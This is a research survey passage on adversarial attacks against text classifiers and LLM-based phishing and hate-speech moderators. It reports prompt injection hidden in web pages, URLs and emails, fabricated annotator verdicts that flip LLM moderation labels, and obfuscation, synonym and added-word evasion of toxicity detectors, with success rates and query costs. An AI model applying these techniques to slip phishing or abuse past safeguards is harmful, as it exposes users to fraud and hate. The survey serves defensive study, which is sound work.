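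Text hidden in the source generally worked better than text in the displayed page or its images. The visual attacks depended on how well the model could read faint or tiny text, so a model with better vision may be easier to attack this way.

An attack could work through the page's address alone. When the researchers left the page unchanged and put the message only in its address, the minimal prompt failed on 20% of 200 samples with GPT-5, 33.5% with Grok 4 Fast, 22% with Llama 4 and none with Gemma 3.

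The researchers also made 225 altered pages from copies of 25 real phishing sites that all four models had detected. With the minimal prompt, the attacks succeeded 52.0 to 77.8% of the time, so the weakness isn't limited to artificial pages.

Koide and colleagues searched for real phishing sites that used prompt injection against language models and found no clear examples. *Fooling AI Agents*, a 2026 report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a close parallel in advertising, a scam page selling "military glasses" that the team reported in December 2025. The page's hidden text combined false system instructions with a claim that a compliance team had already approved the advertisement. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a deployed ad checker.

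Injected prompts found on the web may also be weaker than those designed for experiments. Khodayari (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found that models complied with them at most 8% of the time. Compliance was highest when smaller models received a page as plain text, and keeping the page's structure reduced it. The study covers web prompts in general, so its rates aren't estimates for phishing detectors.

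### InjectDefuser

InjectDefuser adds three protections to a phishing detector. The first is a stricter prompt, which places the page's source between markers with a random identifier that the attacker can't predict. The prompt tells the model to treat everything between them as untrusted and to ignore commands and claims about research or training. It also splits the page's address into its parts, so that reassuring words at the front don't distract from the actual domain.

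The second protection looks up the legitimate domains of the brand that the page appears to represent and adds them to the prompt. The model can then check the page's claims against this list, but the check is reliable only if the list is complete and up to date. The third protection checks the format of the model's answer, repairs small errors and treats serious ones as possible signs of manipulation.

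With GPT-5, only 5 of the 2,000 attacks on the imitation pages still succeeded, but attacks succeeded on 20 of the 225 pages from altered real sites (8.9%). The success rates on those altered pages were much higher for the other models, at 20.4% for Gemma 3, 25.8% for Grok 4 Fast and 48.0% for Llama 4. When the message was only in the address, InjectDefuser did worse than the detailed prompt with Grok 4 Fast, letting 8% of attacks succeed compared with 2%.

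A defence can also lower the attack success rate by making the detector flag more pages of every kind. Koide and colleagues therefore tested InjectDefuser on 250 legitimate, little-visited websites. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 1.6% of them with the minimal prompt and 1.2% with InjectDefuser. For Gemma 3, the share rose from 6.5% to 25.2%, so some of its apparent resistance probably comes from flagging more pages overall.

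The extra processing takes only about 3 of the 15 seconds that GPT-5 needed per site. It is less clear how well the defence would work against an attacker who had studied it, because the researchers tested only simple, single attempts. Vassilev and colleagues warn that no current mitigation fully protects against prompt injection, and suggest designing systems on the assumption that it will sometimes succeed.

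### Injection in phishing emails

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* reports much lower rates for email. On 1,000 phishing and 1,000 safe emails without any attack, GPT-4o was 95% accurate, Claude Sonnet 4 94% and Grok-3 88%. After the researchers added one instruction to the 1,000 phishing emails, GPT-4o missed 4.2% of them, Claude Sonnet 4 1.3% and Grok-3 12.3%. The study doesn't report how many of these emails each model missed without the instruction, so the instruction may not have caused all of these failures.

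A second experiment allows a better comparison. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite phishing emails in professional language, which left 189 usable versions. They then made six copies of each and added a different injected message to each copy, making 1,134 emails. The table shows the share that each model missed.

| Version of the email | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten | 4.2% | 12.7% | 0% |
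| Rewritten, with injected text | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

For two of the three models, the injected text made the phishing easier to detect, probably because the messages openly demanded or asserted a safe classification and the models treated this as a sign of fraud. Against those two models, an attacker would have done better to use the rewriting alone.

The study's conclusion gives attack success rates of 10 to 40%, but none of its injection results exceeds 12.3%. These results differ from the website results partly because the email study excluded answers without a clear label, whereas Koide and colleagues counted them as successful attacks. The two studies also used different models and injected messages, so they don't show that email detectors are safer than website detectors.

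### Fabricated reviewer feedback

False testimony can also come from outside the message. On some platforms, a language model makes a first judgement, a human reviewer comments on it, and the model then decides again. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of false reviewer comments. They call defending a hateful post whitewashing and condemning a harmless one smearing.

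In one experiment, a model first labelled a post as hateful or normal. It then received the post again, with its own label and a verdict attributed to a trained annotator, and gave a final label. The false verdict always supported the wrong answer. The simplest version only stated the opposite label. Other versions added a general rule that narrowed or widened the definition of hate speech, a reason specific to the post, or both.

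The posts came from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which contains social-media posts involving stereotypes, and the Implicit Hate Corpus, which emphasises indirect hate. The table shows the share of Social Bias Inference Corpus posts that each model labelled correctly before and after a false verdict with both a rule and a reason was added.

| Model | Hateful posts, before | Hateful posts, after | Harmless posts, before | Harmless posts, after |
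|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.7% | 56.1% | 90.1% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89.3% | 64.2% | 80.2% | 38.9% |
| Claude 4.5 | 82.5% | 34.1% | 88.7% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.2% | 38.1% | 66.6% | 6.4% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 65.0% | 59.8% | 91.5% | 30.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1% | 0.8% | 70.9% | 7.5% |

Accuracy before the attack was a poor predictor of resistance to it. Claude 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy of the six models before the attack but lost more than half of it. Gemma4-E4B reversed only 8% of its correct judgements on hateful posts but 66% of those on harmless ones. Llama-3.1-8B reversed 99% and 90% respectively, so the attack was slightly more effective on hateful posts. A platform that measured only missed abuse would consider Gemma4-E4B robust, although a dishonest reviewer could use it to remove most harmless posts.

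The simplest false verdict gives no reason for its label, so it isolates the effect of testimony. It lowered GPT-5.1's overall accuracy only from 83.9% to 80.5%, but Claude 4.5's fell from 85.6% to 41.8%. When Lu and colleagues then asked GPT-5.1 to reconsider, without arguing for either label, its accuracy fell further.

A platform that discards all reviewers' comments loses the honest ones, which improve accuracy. When the reviewer argued for the correct label, with a rule and a reason, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the first collection rose from 75.9% to 97.3%. Accuracy fell to 22.3% when the reviewer argued for the wrong label. The model followed the reviewer in both cases, and apparently could barely tell a good argument from a bad one.

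Lu and colleagues tried three ways to limit the damage. Placing a truthful annotator's verdict before the false one raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 22.3% to 53.7%, but mainly because the model then called almost everything hateful. It labelled 99.8% of the hateful posts correctly and only 7.6% of the harmless ones. A real platform also wouldn't know in advance which verdict was truthful. Telling the model afterwards to ignore the annotator's opinion raised accuracy to 44.3% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 47.3% to 49.6% for Gemma4-E4B.

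Fine-tuning on examples of such exchanges worked far better. Qwen3-8B reached 87.6% accuracy without an attack and 84.6% with one, and two other small models improved similarly. However, a model that had learned to ignore every reviewer would also do well on this test, and it would no longer benefit from honest corrections. A fair test would include both true and false comments.

### Where these attacks belong

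Hidden instructions and hidden testimony are forms of feature corruption because they change only the model's input. A visitor to a phishing site still sees the same deceptive page, so its true label is still phishing.

Visible claims can be content distortion, like the added sentence that turned a phishing email into a warning. Visitors who read that a login page is part of a security course may decide not to enter a password. Koide and colleagues didn't test whether people notice their faint or tiny text, so classifying those versions as feature corruption requires assuming that people don't.

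Fabricated feedback changes the material that accompanies the post in the prompt. It leaves the learned weights, the tokens extracted from the post and even the post's source unchanged. To cover this attack, the second test question has to include everything the model receives when it classifies the post. With that addition, fabricated feedback is also feature corruption, since readers see the original post.

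None of the five older types describes these attacks. Good-word injection is the closest because it also adds text, but it doesn't depend on the claims or instructions in that text. Obfuscation and synonym replacement alter the harmful words, which these attacks leave unchanged, and the other two types act on training. A false verdict could later become a changed label if the platform trained on its own decisions.

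The five types date from a time when classifiers could only weigh a message's features. Those classifiers couldn't follow instructions in a message, accept a reviewer's claim or refuse to answer, so nobody needed names for attacks that rely on these behaviours. The broader scheme of Barreno and colleagues still covers such attacks. All are exploratory, because they don't interfere with training. Whitewashing and most injection against phishing detectors are attacks on integrity, while smearing is an attack on availability because it gets legitimate posts blocked.

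## Whether the message survives, and whether the attack type can be recognised

Describing obfuscation as feature corruption assumes that people still read the same message afterwards. Researchers can test this by asking people to classify the altered texts. If their answer has changed along with the classifier's, the attack has failed.

### How often the true label survives

The largest test of this kind uses TCAB, the collection of attacked texts by Asthana and colleagues. They trained three transformer classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) on each of six text datasets and ran twelve attack programs against the classifiers. Three datasets are for sentiment analysis and consist of film reviews or tweets about climate change, and the other three are for abuse detection. The attacks succeeded 61% of the time against XLNet, 63% against BERT and 66% against RoBERTa, and produced 1,504,607 texts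 with a flipped prediction.

Crowd workers then rated 5,581 of these texts from 1 to 5 for toxicity or sentiment. Five people rated each text, without seeing the original. A text kept its label if its median rating was above 3 for an abusive comment or a positive text, below 3 for a negative text, or exactly 3 for a neutral tweet.

By this rule, 81% of the abusive comments kept their label, but only 51% of the sentiment texts did. If these figures are taken at face value, about half of the successful attacks on sentiment classifiers may not have caused a mistake.

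One likely reason for the gap is that abusive comments often contain more than one insult. In an example from Wikipedia, several programs altered only the first insult. XLNet had classified the original as toxic with 98.3% confidence, but it classified the altered versions as non-toxic, though most readers would still find them abusive. A film review, by contrast, may depend on one word. When a program changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", it reversed the opinion, so the classifier was right to change its answer. The usual substitutes for an insult are also insults, but programs that look for similar words can easily replace a word of praise or blame with its opposite.

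Length doesn't explain the gap. The abusive tweets average 14 words and the long film reviews 231, yet the tweets kept their label far more often.

The rating method probably explains some of the lost labels. If five people rated a text at random, their median would be above 3 only about 32% of the time, so careless or undecided raters make labels appear lost. Only 35% of the long film reviews altered by VIPER kept their label, compared with 87% of the Wikipedia comments, even though VIPER only swaps characters for similar-looking ones, which shouldn't change the opinion a review expresses. The raters may have found the reviews hard to read and settled on a middle score. Every comment in the abuse test was originally toxic, so a rater who tended to call things toxic would have raised the abuse figure. A similar tendency towards "positive" would partly cancel out in the sentiment texts.

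Asthana and colleagues report no ratings of unaltered texts, which would have shown how often people disagree with the original labels anyway. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, do so for sentiment. They asked 378 people to label reviews as positive or negative, including reviews altered by nine word-replacement programs. The participants agreed with the original label for 88.8% of the unaltered texts and 71.9% of the altered ones. The attacks therefore account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement on altered texts.

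Participants agreed with the original label for only 55.4% of the texts altered by BAE, barely better than guessing between two options. For TextFooler the figure was 85.9%, not significantly different from unaltered text. In TCAB, however, only 41 to 54% of TextFooler's sentiment texts kept their label. The two studies may have used different program settings and texts, and they also asked different questions. A reader who finds a text mildly negative has to choose "negative" in the first study but may choose the middle score in TCAB.

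Which attack looks strongest also depends on how often the attacked texts keep their true label. The table shows each program's success rate in TCAB multiplied by the share of its rated texts that kept their label. These are rough estimates, since each share comes from about 90 texts.

| Program | Main change | Short film reviews: flipped | Flipped, label kept | Wikipedia comments: flipped | Flipped, label kept |
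|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words | 94% | 40% | 82% | 61% |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 79% | 46% | 79% | 66% |
| PSO | Words | 72% | 37% | 31% | 23% |
| BAE | Words | 68% | 21% | 61% | 48% |
| VIPER | Characters | 63% | 34% | 66% | 57% |

TextFooler flips the most predictions in both columns, but DeepWordBug flips the most when only attacks that keep the label are counted. We would expect this from the division between feature corruption and content distortion. On all six collections, the programs that mainly edit characters kept the label more often, on average, than those that replace words. This comparison leaves out HotFlip, because the descriptions of its TCAB version conflict. The difference was only 1 to 11 percentage points. Noise in the ratings could hide a larger one, but character edits can also change the message. One program misspelt an insult as "moon", and another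 turned a slur into "regarded".

Keeping the label is also a low standard, because a comment can remain toxic after its meaning has changed. Asthana and colleagues note that checking whether the whole meaning is preserved often gives much lower rates.

### What happens when attacks have to obey their own rules

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* applies such a check. It sets out four constraints that an altered text may have to meet, depending on the attacker's purpose:

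- **Semantics:** it keeps the meaning of the original.
- **Grammaticality:** it introduces no grammatical errors.
- **Overlap:** it shares most of its characters with the original.
- **Non-suspicion:** it doesn't look altered.

The study tested TextFooler and an older synonym-replacement program, GeneticAttack. Judges saw the original and altered texts together and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the meaning was the same. The researchers set the minimum for success at an average of 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler scored 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of GeneticAttack's. In one case, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

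The researchers then built a stricter version, TFAdjusted, which searches like TextFooler but rejects more replacements. They raised the minimum similarity between the vectors of the old and new words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the vectors of the original and altered sentences, and added the grammar checker. The table shows the results against BERT.

| Collection | Meaning score, TextFooler | Meaning score, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
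|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews of businesses | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The rule on word similarity caused most of the fall in the success rate. Without it, the rate rose again to between 53 and 87%, depending on the collection. Without the rule on sentences, it rose to between 23 and 45%, and dropping the grammar checker added less than two percentage points. TextFooler's success evidently came mostly from using words that were not close synonyms.

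The small filter shows why strict rules make attacks much harder. If the rules allow "complimentary" for "free" but reject "award" for "prize" and "press" for "click", the message "complimentary prize click" still has a likelihood ratio of 60, and the filter blocks it.

Comparisons between attacks can also mislead when their constraints differ in strictness. TextFooler looked stronger than GeneticAttack in published results. Under the same constraints, GeneticAttack's search was slightly more successful, at 95.0% against 91.1% with the loose constraints and 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict ones, but GeneticAttack needed more than 40 times as many queries.

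The low success rates of TFAdjusted don't prove that BERT is safe from every rewording that preserves the meaning. A similarity score only approximates a reader's judgement, and a threshold of 0.98 may reject many good paraphrases. An attacker who checks each version personally, or with a language model, doesn't have to apply that threshold. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) raises the opposite problem, that an apparent success may come from an error in the constraint, and suggests attacking the constraints directly to test their reliability.

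### Whether the change has to go unnoticed

Researchers disagree most about non-suspicion, the requirement that people must not easily notice the change. The idea comes from attacks on images, but *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) applies it to text too. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) gives a practical reason. People and grammar checkers readily spot invalid words and faulty syntax, so an attack that produces them is unlikely to work on a real system. The paper accepts such examples only for making a classifier more robust.

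Dyrmishi and colleagues add that spam, phishing, fake news and hate speech must still affect a human reader after passing the filter. They therefore require an altered text to be valid, so that readers assign it the same class as the original, and natural, so that it seems to come from a human. Many current attacks fail that standard. Participants judged 60.3% of the altered texts to be computer-altered and could identify about half of the changed words.

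*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) rejects the requirement that changes to the text go unnoticed, based on what real attackers want. Someone trying to get an insult past an abuse filter needs the reader to understand it, but it doesn't matter if the reader also notices the odd spelling.

This seems right for abuse, but it doesn't apply to every kind of message. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, accept the example but give two counterexamples. A fake review is useless if readers dismiss it as machine-made, and a phishing email has to look plausible to people who have learned to treat errors as a warning sign. The disagreement is therefore largely about which attacker to study, since a phisher needs the reader's trust and an abuser doesn't. Sometimes the reader is even on the attacker's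 side. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* mentions people who download an illegally shared document and don't care that it was altered to evade detection, as long as they can read it. In all these cases the message has to survive, but only some of them require the change to go unnoticed.

Tonni and colleagues also object to treating suspicion as yes or no. A row of strange synonyms looks more suspicious than a single typo, which may look like an ordinary human mistake. They collected 3,715 ratings of short film reviews on a scale from 1 (certainly human) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer).

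| Text | Main change | Average suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.05 |
| Alzantot (the method behind GeneticAttack) | Words | 2.23 |
| TextFooler | Words | 2.24 |
| Pruthi | Characters | 2.55 |
| BAE | Words | 2.68 |

All the averages are on the human side of the scale. The Pruthi program's misspellings raised no more suspicion than BAE's replacement words, so character edits are not always the most conspicuous. Dyrmishi and colleagues had left character attacks out of their study partly because they considered them easy to detect.

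These ratings make the figure of 60.3% look less reliable. If scores of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, Tonni and colleagues' raters suspected 27% of the altered texts and 17% of the originals. If every score above 1 counts, they suspected 71% and 61%. The gap is 10 percentage points either way, compared with 39 in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, whose participants suspected 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals. The two studies also rank BAE and TextFooler in opposite orders, and Tonni and colleagues can't explain why.

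Suspicion also depends on what readers expect. When Tonni and colleagues told raters that most of the texts were altered, their average score for original texts rose from 2.05 to 2.42. An employee who has just taken a course on phishing may also become warier of legitimate email. Raters often disagreed with each other, and all three gave the same score to only 43 of 315 sentences.

Common measures of word overlap between the original and altered texts barely correlated with these scores (around −0.06). Tonni and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict the human ratings, and showed that an attack program can use the model's predictions as an additional constraint to produce less suspicious text.

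### Recognising an attack from its traces

Software can look for traces that a reader misses. Asthana and colleagues built TCAB mainly for this purpose. They distinguish attack detection, or determining whether someone has altered a text, from attack labelling, or identifying the program used. In *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, an earlier paper on the same data, Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2022) explain that labelling is useful because many accounts using the same program may belong to one campaign, while an unfamiliar attack may point to an opponent with more skill and resources.

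Both papers combine a BERT vector of the text with three groups of features:

- **Text features** describe the surface, such as the number of punctuation marks, the average word length, and how many words mix capital and small letters. Lookalike characters show up in the count of characters outside the basic Latin set.
- **Language-model features** measure how predictable the text is. RoBERTa estimates how probable each token is in its context, and GPT-2 does the same for longer stretches. Misspellings and awkward synonyms tend to be improbable.
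- **Target-classifier features** describe how the attacked classifier responds, including its output probabilities, its internal activations and its gradients. They can reveal an edit that looks harmless but has an unusual effect on the classifier.

A second classifier, either logistic regression or a set of decision trees, then makes the decision. The table shows how accuracy on attacks against RoBERTa changed as Xie and colleagues added each group to a tree-based system. Guessing would score 50% for detecting an attack and about 8% for naming it, where there are twelve possible answers.

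| Features | Detection, short film reviews | Detection, Wikipedia | Naming, short film reviews | Naming, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT vector | 73.2% | 82.3% | 32.0% | 24.8% |
| + text | 84.4% | 84.0% | 53.8% | 47.5% |
| + language model | 86.5% | 86.0% | 56.6% | 50.0% |
| + target classifier | 89.5% | 93.3% | 62.8% | 51.5% |

Surface features helped most in identifying which program produced an attack, probably because each program corrupts text in its own way. The target classifier's response was more useful for detecting attacks on Wikipedia comments, but it helped little in identifying the program behind them.

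Asthana and colleagues improved on these results by first training BERT on the task itself. Averaged over all collections and target classifiers, their system detected attacks with 91.7% accuracy and identified the program with 66.7% accuracy.

The detection figure comes from a test that gives altered and unaltered texts equal weight, whereas most real messages are unaltered. Suppose that 1 message in 100 carries an attack and that the detector correctly classifies 91.7% of each kind. Out of 10,000 messages, it would flag 92 of the 100 altered ones and 822 of the 9,900 unaltered ones, so about nine in ten flags would be false alarms. A service could use such a detector to select accounts for closer inspection, but it would raise too many false alarms to be suitable for blocking messages automatically.

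Detection worked fairly well on unfamiliar attacks. When Xie and colleagues left one attack program out of the training data, the tree-based system distinguished that program's texts from unaltered ones with an average accuracy of 86%, though the lowest result was 66%. When the target classifier was unfamiliar, the system was 87% accurate at detecting attacks and 57% accurate at identifying which attack was used. But it had to be trained separately on each collection of texts, and neither paper tests an attacker who tries to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier.

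A classifier may have judged a flagged text correctly. TCAB, for example, counts the version with "enthusiastic" as an attack even though the classifier's new answer is correct. A detector can identify text that a program has altered, but a reader still has to decide whether the alteration changed the message.

### Which attacks look alike

Xie and colleagues found that programs that replace words were easier to tell apart than most of those that misspell them. Random typos look much the same whichever program made them, while a thesaurus and a language model tend to suggest different replacement words. VIPER was the exception among the character-based programs because its unusual symbols are easy to recognise. The system often confused GeneticAttack with HotFlip.

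That last confusion is hard to classify because Xie and colleagues call HotFlip a word-level attack when they discuss their results but list it as character-level in their table of methods. If HotFlip replaced words in this collection, as GeneticAttack does, the system confused two forms of synonym replacement, but if it changed characters, the system confused obfuscation with synonym replacement. A program's name is evidently not enough to determine its type, since toolkits can implement the same method differently.

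The results suggest that obfuscation and synonym replacement leave different traces. The system had to identify which of eleven programs, if any, had altered a text. Choosing the wrong program of the right type counted as an error, so its accuracy in recognising the type must be at least as high as the 66.7% for identifying the program. Asthana and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which a system would only have to determine whether an attack changed characters, words or both, but they give no results for it.

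Even a perfect score on that test would show that only some of the attack types in the taxonomy can be recognised, because TCAB contains no messages padded with good words. Poisoning and label change may leave nothing in the message to recognise.

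## Attacks on abusive-language detection

Spam has to lead to a sale and a phishing email has to look trustworthy, but an insult does its harm as soon as the target or the audience understands it, however odd the spelling. An insult also doesn't need a link, so a detector can't rely on a list of known bad addresses, as SpamAssassin could. Obfuscation and added harmless words suit abusers better than synonym replacement, because they leave the insult in place, while a synonym may soften it.

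Most abusers know little about the detector. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* points out that ordinary users are unlikely to see its weights or raw scores. However, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service return scores to anyone who registers for free access, so an attacker can test messages on them privately before posting.

Poisoning and label change depend on who supplies the labels for retraining. *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024) recommends frequent retraining because the vocabulary of abuse keeps changing. Paid crowd workers label most research collections. Platforms can use professional moderators and user reports, but groups of users may organise to submit false reports. An audience that enjoys an insult has no reason to report it, so the detector may never learn from it.

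### Seven detectors and six attacks

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, brought good-word attacks from spam to hate speech and compared them with other simple edits. They rebuilt seven detectors from four earlier papers. Two of these used character n-grams, which are fragments of one to five characters, and the other five used whole words. The attacker could not see the detectors' parameters. A program altered the hateful test messages in six ways:

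- **Changed words:** it swapped two inner letters of a word, or replaced letters with similar-looking digits.
- **Changed word boundaries:** it put a space inside each content word, or removed every space.
- **Added words:** it appended 10 to 50 random words, either common English words or common words from the harmless training messages.

Only the last version requires some knowledge of the training data. The table shows each detector's F1 on hate speech. Tweets A, B and C are three different collections.

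| Detector and training data | Unaltered | Letters swapped | Digits | Spaces inserted | Spaces removed | Common words added | Harmless-class words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, logistic regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Characters, simple neural network, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Words, convolutional and recurrent network, tweets A | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
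| Words, same network, tweets B | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Words, same network, tweets C | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Words, LSTM, tweets B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Words, logistic regression, tweets A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Removing the spaces defeated every word-based detector, because the whole message became one unknown token. The character-based detectors still found most of their fragments, but removing spaces did them some harm, probably because it destroys the fragments that mark where words begin and end. Inserting spaces did them no harm, partly because fragments survive on either side of the space. A space after the third letter of "stupid", for example, leaves "stu" and "pid" intact.

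Both character-based detectors were trained on Wikipedia comments and all the word-based ones on tweets, so some of the difference may come from the data. But the data can't explain why joining the words together reduced only the word-based detectors' scores to almost zero.

Character features gave no such protection against added words, which leave the hateful fragments intact but outweigh them. The word-based logistic regression was the only detector that added words barely affected. It had separate classes for hateful, offensive and other tweets. Most of its non-hateful training tweets were offensive, so ordinary words were poor evidence that a tweet was not hateful.

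Gröndahl and colleagues then retrained the detectors on altered messages. This largely undid the effect of added words on the two-class detectors, but barely protected word-based detectors against removed spaces. For character-based detectors, a simpler remedy is to remove all spaces before both training and classification. An attacker then gains nothing by adding or removing spaces, and the change lowers F1 on hate speech by at most 0.03.

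The attack that the paper is named after removes all the spaces and appends the word "love". It reduced the F1 of the word-based detectors to 0.01 or less. The F1 of the character-based detectors fell to 0.52 and 0.55, only slightly lower than after removing the spaces alone.

Gröndahl and colleagues also tried the "love" attack on Perspective, using nine sentences from the 2017 test. The 2017 disguises had become much less effective. Disguised sentences that once scored 0.02 to 0.20 now scored 0.38 to 0.94, and *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) also reports high scores for them. The "love" attack, however, lowered all nine to between 0.15 and 0.37, below Perspective's 0.40 threshold for comments unlikely to be toxic. Nine sentences are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a classifier can resist known disguises and still be fooled by a new combination.

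Gröndahl and colleagues admit that joined-up words are harder to read, but argue that the attacker mainly wants to get the message across, even if the reader has to make some effort. They didn't test this on readers.

They see added words as the more fundamental problem. Adding hateful words can turn an ordinary message into hate speech, but hate speech should still count as hate speech when someone adds harmless words to it. A classifier that weighs the whole text treats both changes alike. They therefore recommend methods that look only for signs of hate, much as the non-negative spam filter ignores good words.

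### Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service in 2026

HateBench, a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues, tested detectors on hate speech written by language models and then attacked that text with standard programs. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on the original 120 texts, a fresh sample of 120 from the same collection, and 120 newly generated texts. An attack succeeded if the score fell below 0.356 for Perspective or 0.37 for OpenAI's service.

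| Program | Perspective, original study | Perspective, same texts | Perspective, new texts | OpenAI, original study | OpenAI, same texts | OpenAI, new texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 78.2% | 77.3% | 79.2% | 72.8% | 71.1% | 76.1% |
| TextBugger | 84.9% | 86.6% | 89.2% | 83.3% | 77.2% | 80.5% |
| PWWS | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 87.6% |
| TextFooler | 96.6% | 96.6% | 91.7% | 97.4% | 99.1% | 96.5% |

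Perspective's results on the same texts hardly changed. OpenAI had replaced its moderation model since the original study, and three of the four attack programs did slightly worse against the new one. TextFooler did slightly better, but it often changes the name of the group that the text abuses, in which case the new model may be right to let the text through. When Becker and colleagues barred TextFooler from changing such names, its success rate was 82.5%, compared with 95.5% in the original study.

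Success rates were lower on the fresh sample, at 71.7 to 88.3% for Perspective and 66.7 to 91.7% for OpenAI. Becker and colleagues suspect that the original sample was too easy. Shen and colleagues had used a lower threshold to select texts than to judge the attacks, so six of the 120 unaltered texts passed OpenAI's old model. Those six probably didn't raise the success rates directly, since the percentages for the original texts fit a total of 114 attacked texts, not 120. Chance may also have contributed, since a measured rate of 80% on 120 texts has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

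For each pairing of program and detector, Becker and colleagues read ten altered texts that had evaded detection, and judged 70 to 100% of them to be as hateful as the original and aimed at the same group. DeepWordBug had a success rate of 71.1% against OpenAI's service, and 80% of the texts they read from that pairing met this standard. This suggests that more than half of its altered texts evaded detection and were still as hateful, although ten texts allow only a rough estimate. A language model that paraphrased whole texts got 84.9% past Perspective, but only three of the ten that the researchers read were as hateful as the originals.

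On the new texts, the programs needed the following average numbers of queries:

| Program | Queries to Perspective | Queries to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 139 | 98 |
| TextBugger | 193 | 154 |
| PWWS | 598 | 572 |
| TextFooler | 429 | 296 |

Perspective's free service allowed one query per second, so an attack took between about two and ten minutes per text.

An attacker can avoid repeated queries for each text by training a private copy of the detector. The copies that Becker and colleagues trained agreed with the originals on 92 to 95% of texts. They ran TextFooler against the copy, then sent each finished text to the real service in a single query. On new texts, this succeeded 32.5 to 35.0% of the time against Perspective and 32.1 to 40.2% against OpenAI. The single-query count excludes training the copy, for which the researchers used thousands of texts.

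Another weakness of the results for new texts is that GPT-5-mini labelled the texts. In a check of 900 texts, it mislabelled 58 harmless ones as hateful but only 19 hateful ones as harmless. Some of the "hate speech" may therefore have been harmless before the attack.

### Language models as moderators

EvoHarmBench, Jian and colleagues' test of Chinese moderation, gives the attacker more freedom. Its posts come from shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Five experienced moderators labelled the posts, and the researchers sorted them into 229 groups, each containing posts with similar intent and style. The rewriting model developed one strategy per group, which tests whether a successful approach can be reused.

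Abusive posts were the hardest of the five categories to get past the leading models. They succeeded 62.5% of the time on average, ranging from 46.8% against GPT-5.5 to 78.6% against GLM 5.1. Against the small open models, they averaged 95.3%. The other categories, such as fraud and pornography, averaged between 78.0% and 91.7% against the leading models. Jian and colleagues suggest that categories with more coded or flexible expressions are especially vulnerable.

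People checked some of the texts that had passed moderation and agreed with 83.8% of the automatic judgements that the harm was still recognisable, so roughly one in six of the counted successes may have failed in practice. However, in most of the disagreements, the automatic judge had missed harm that people recognised. The original posts had already passed moderation once, so the rates don't describe what would happen to ordinary abuse.

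### Training detectors to resist attacks

ToxicTrap is a family of attacks that Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, designed to make toxic text look benign. The recommended version combines character edits with synonyms. Some detectors give a comment several labels at once, such as insult and threat. Against these, an altered comment x′ has to satisfy

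f_benign(x′) = 1 and f_t(x′) = 0 for every toxic label t

so hiding the insult is not enough if the detector still finds a threat.

The attack succeeded on 99.3% of the toxic comments that a two-class detector had recognised, and on 98.8% of those recognised by a detector with several labels. It succeeded 72.2% of the time against a BERT classifier that sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and benign. Each attack took only about 50 queries. The attack was supposed to change at most 10% of the words, but the reported average for the tweets was 19%.

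Some successes again depended on loose synonyms. Without character edits, the attack on tweets succeeded 66.7% of the time when it could choose from the 20 closest words, but only 33.7% when it could choose from five. In one example, a version of the attack that used BERT's suggestions replaced "traitors" with "members", which removed the accusation. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) examined 940,000 texts from more than 20 attack programs and found that many were not valid toxic examples.

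Bespalov and colleagues then retrained the tweet classifier on attacked texts and ran ToxicTrap against it again.

| Training | ToxicTrap's success | F1 on unaltered tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tweets only | 72.2% | 0.730 |
| With texts from ToxicTrap | 11.2% | 0.738 |
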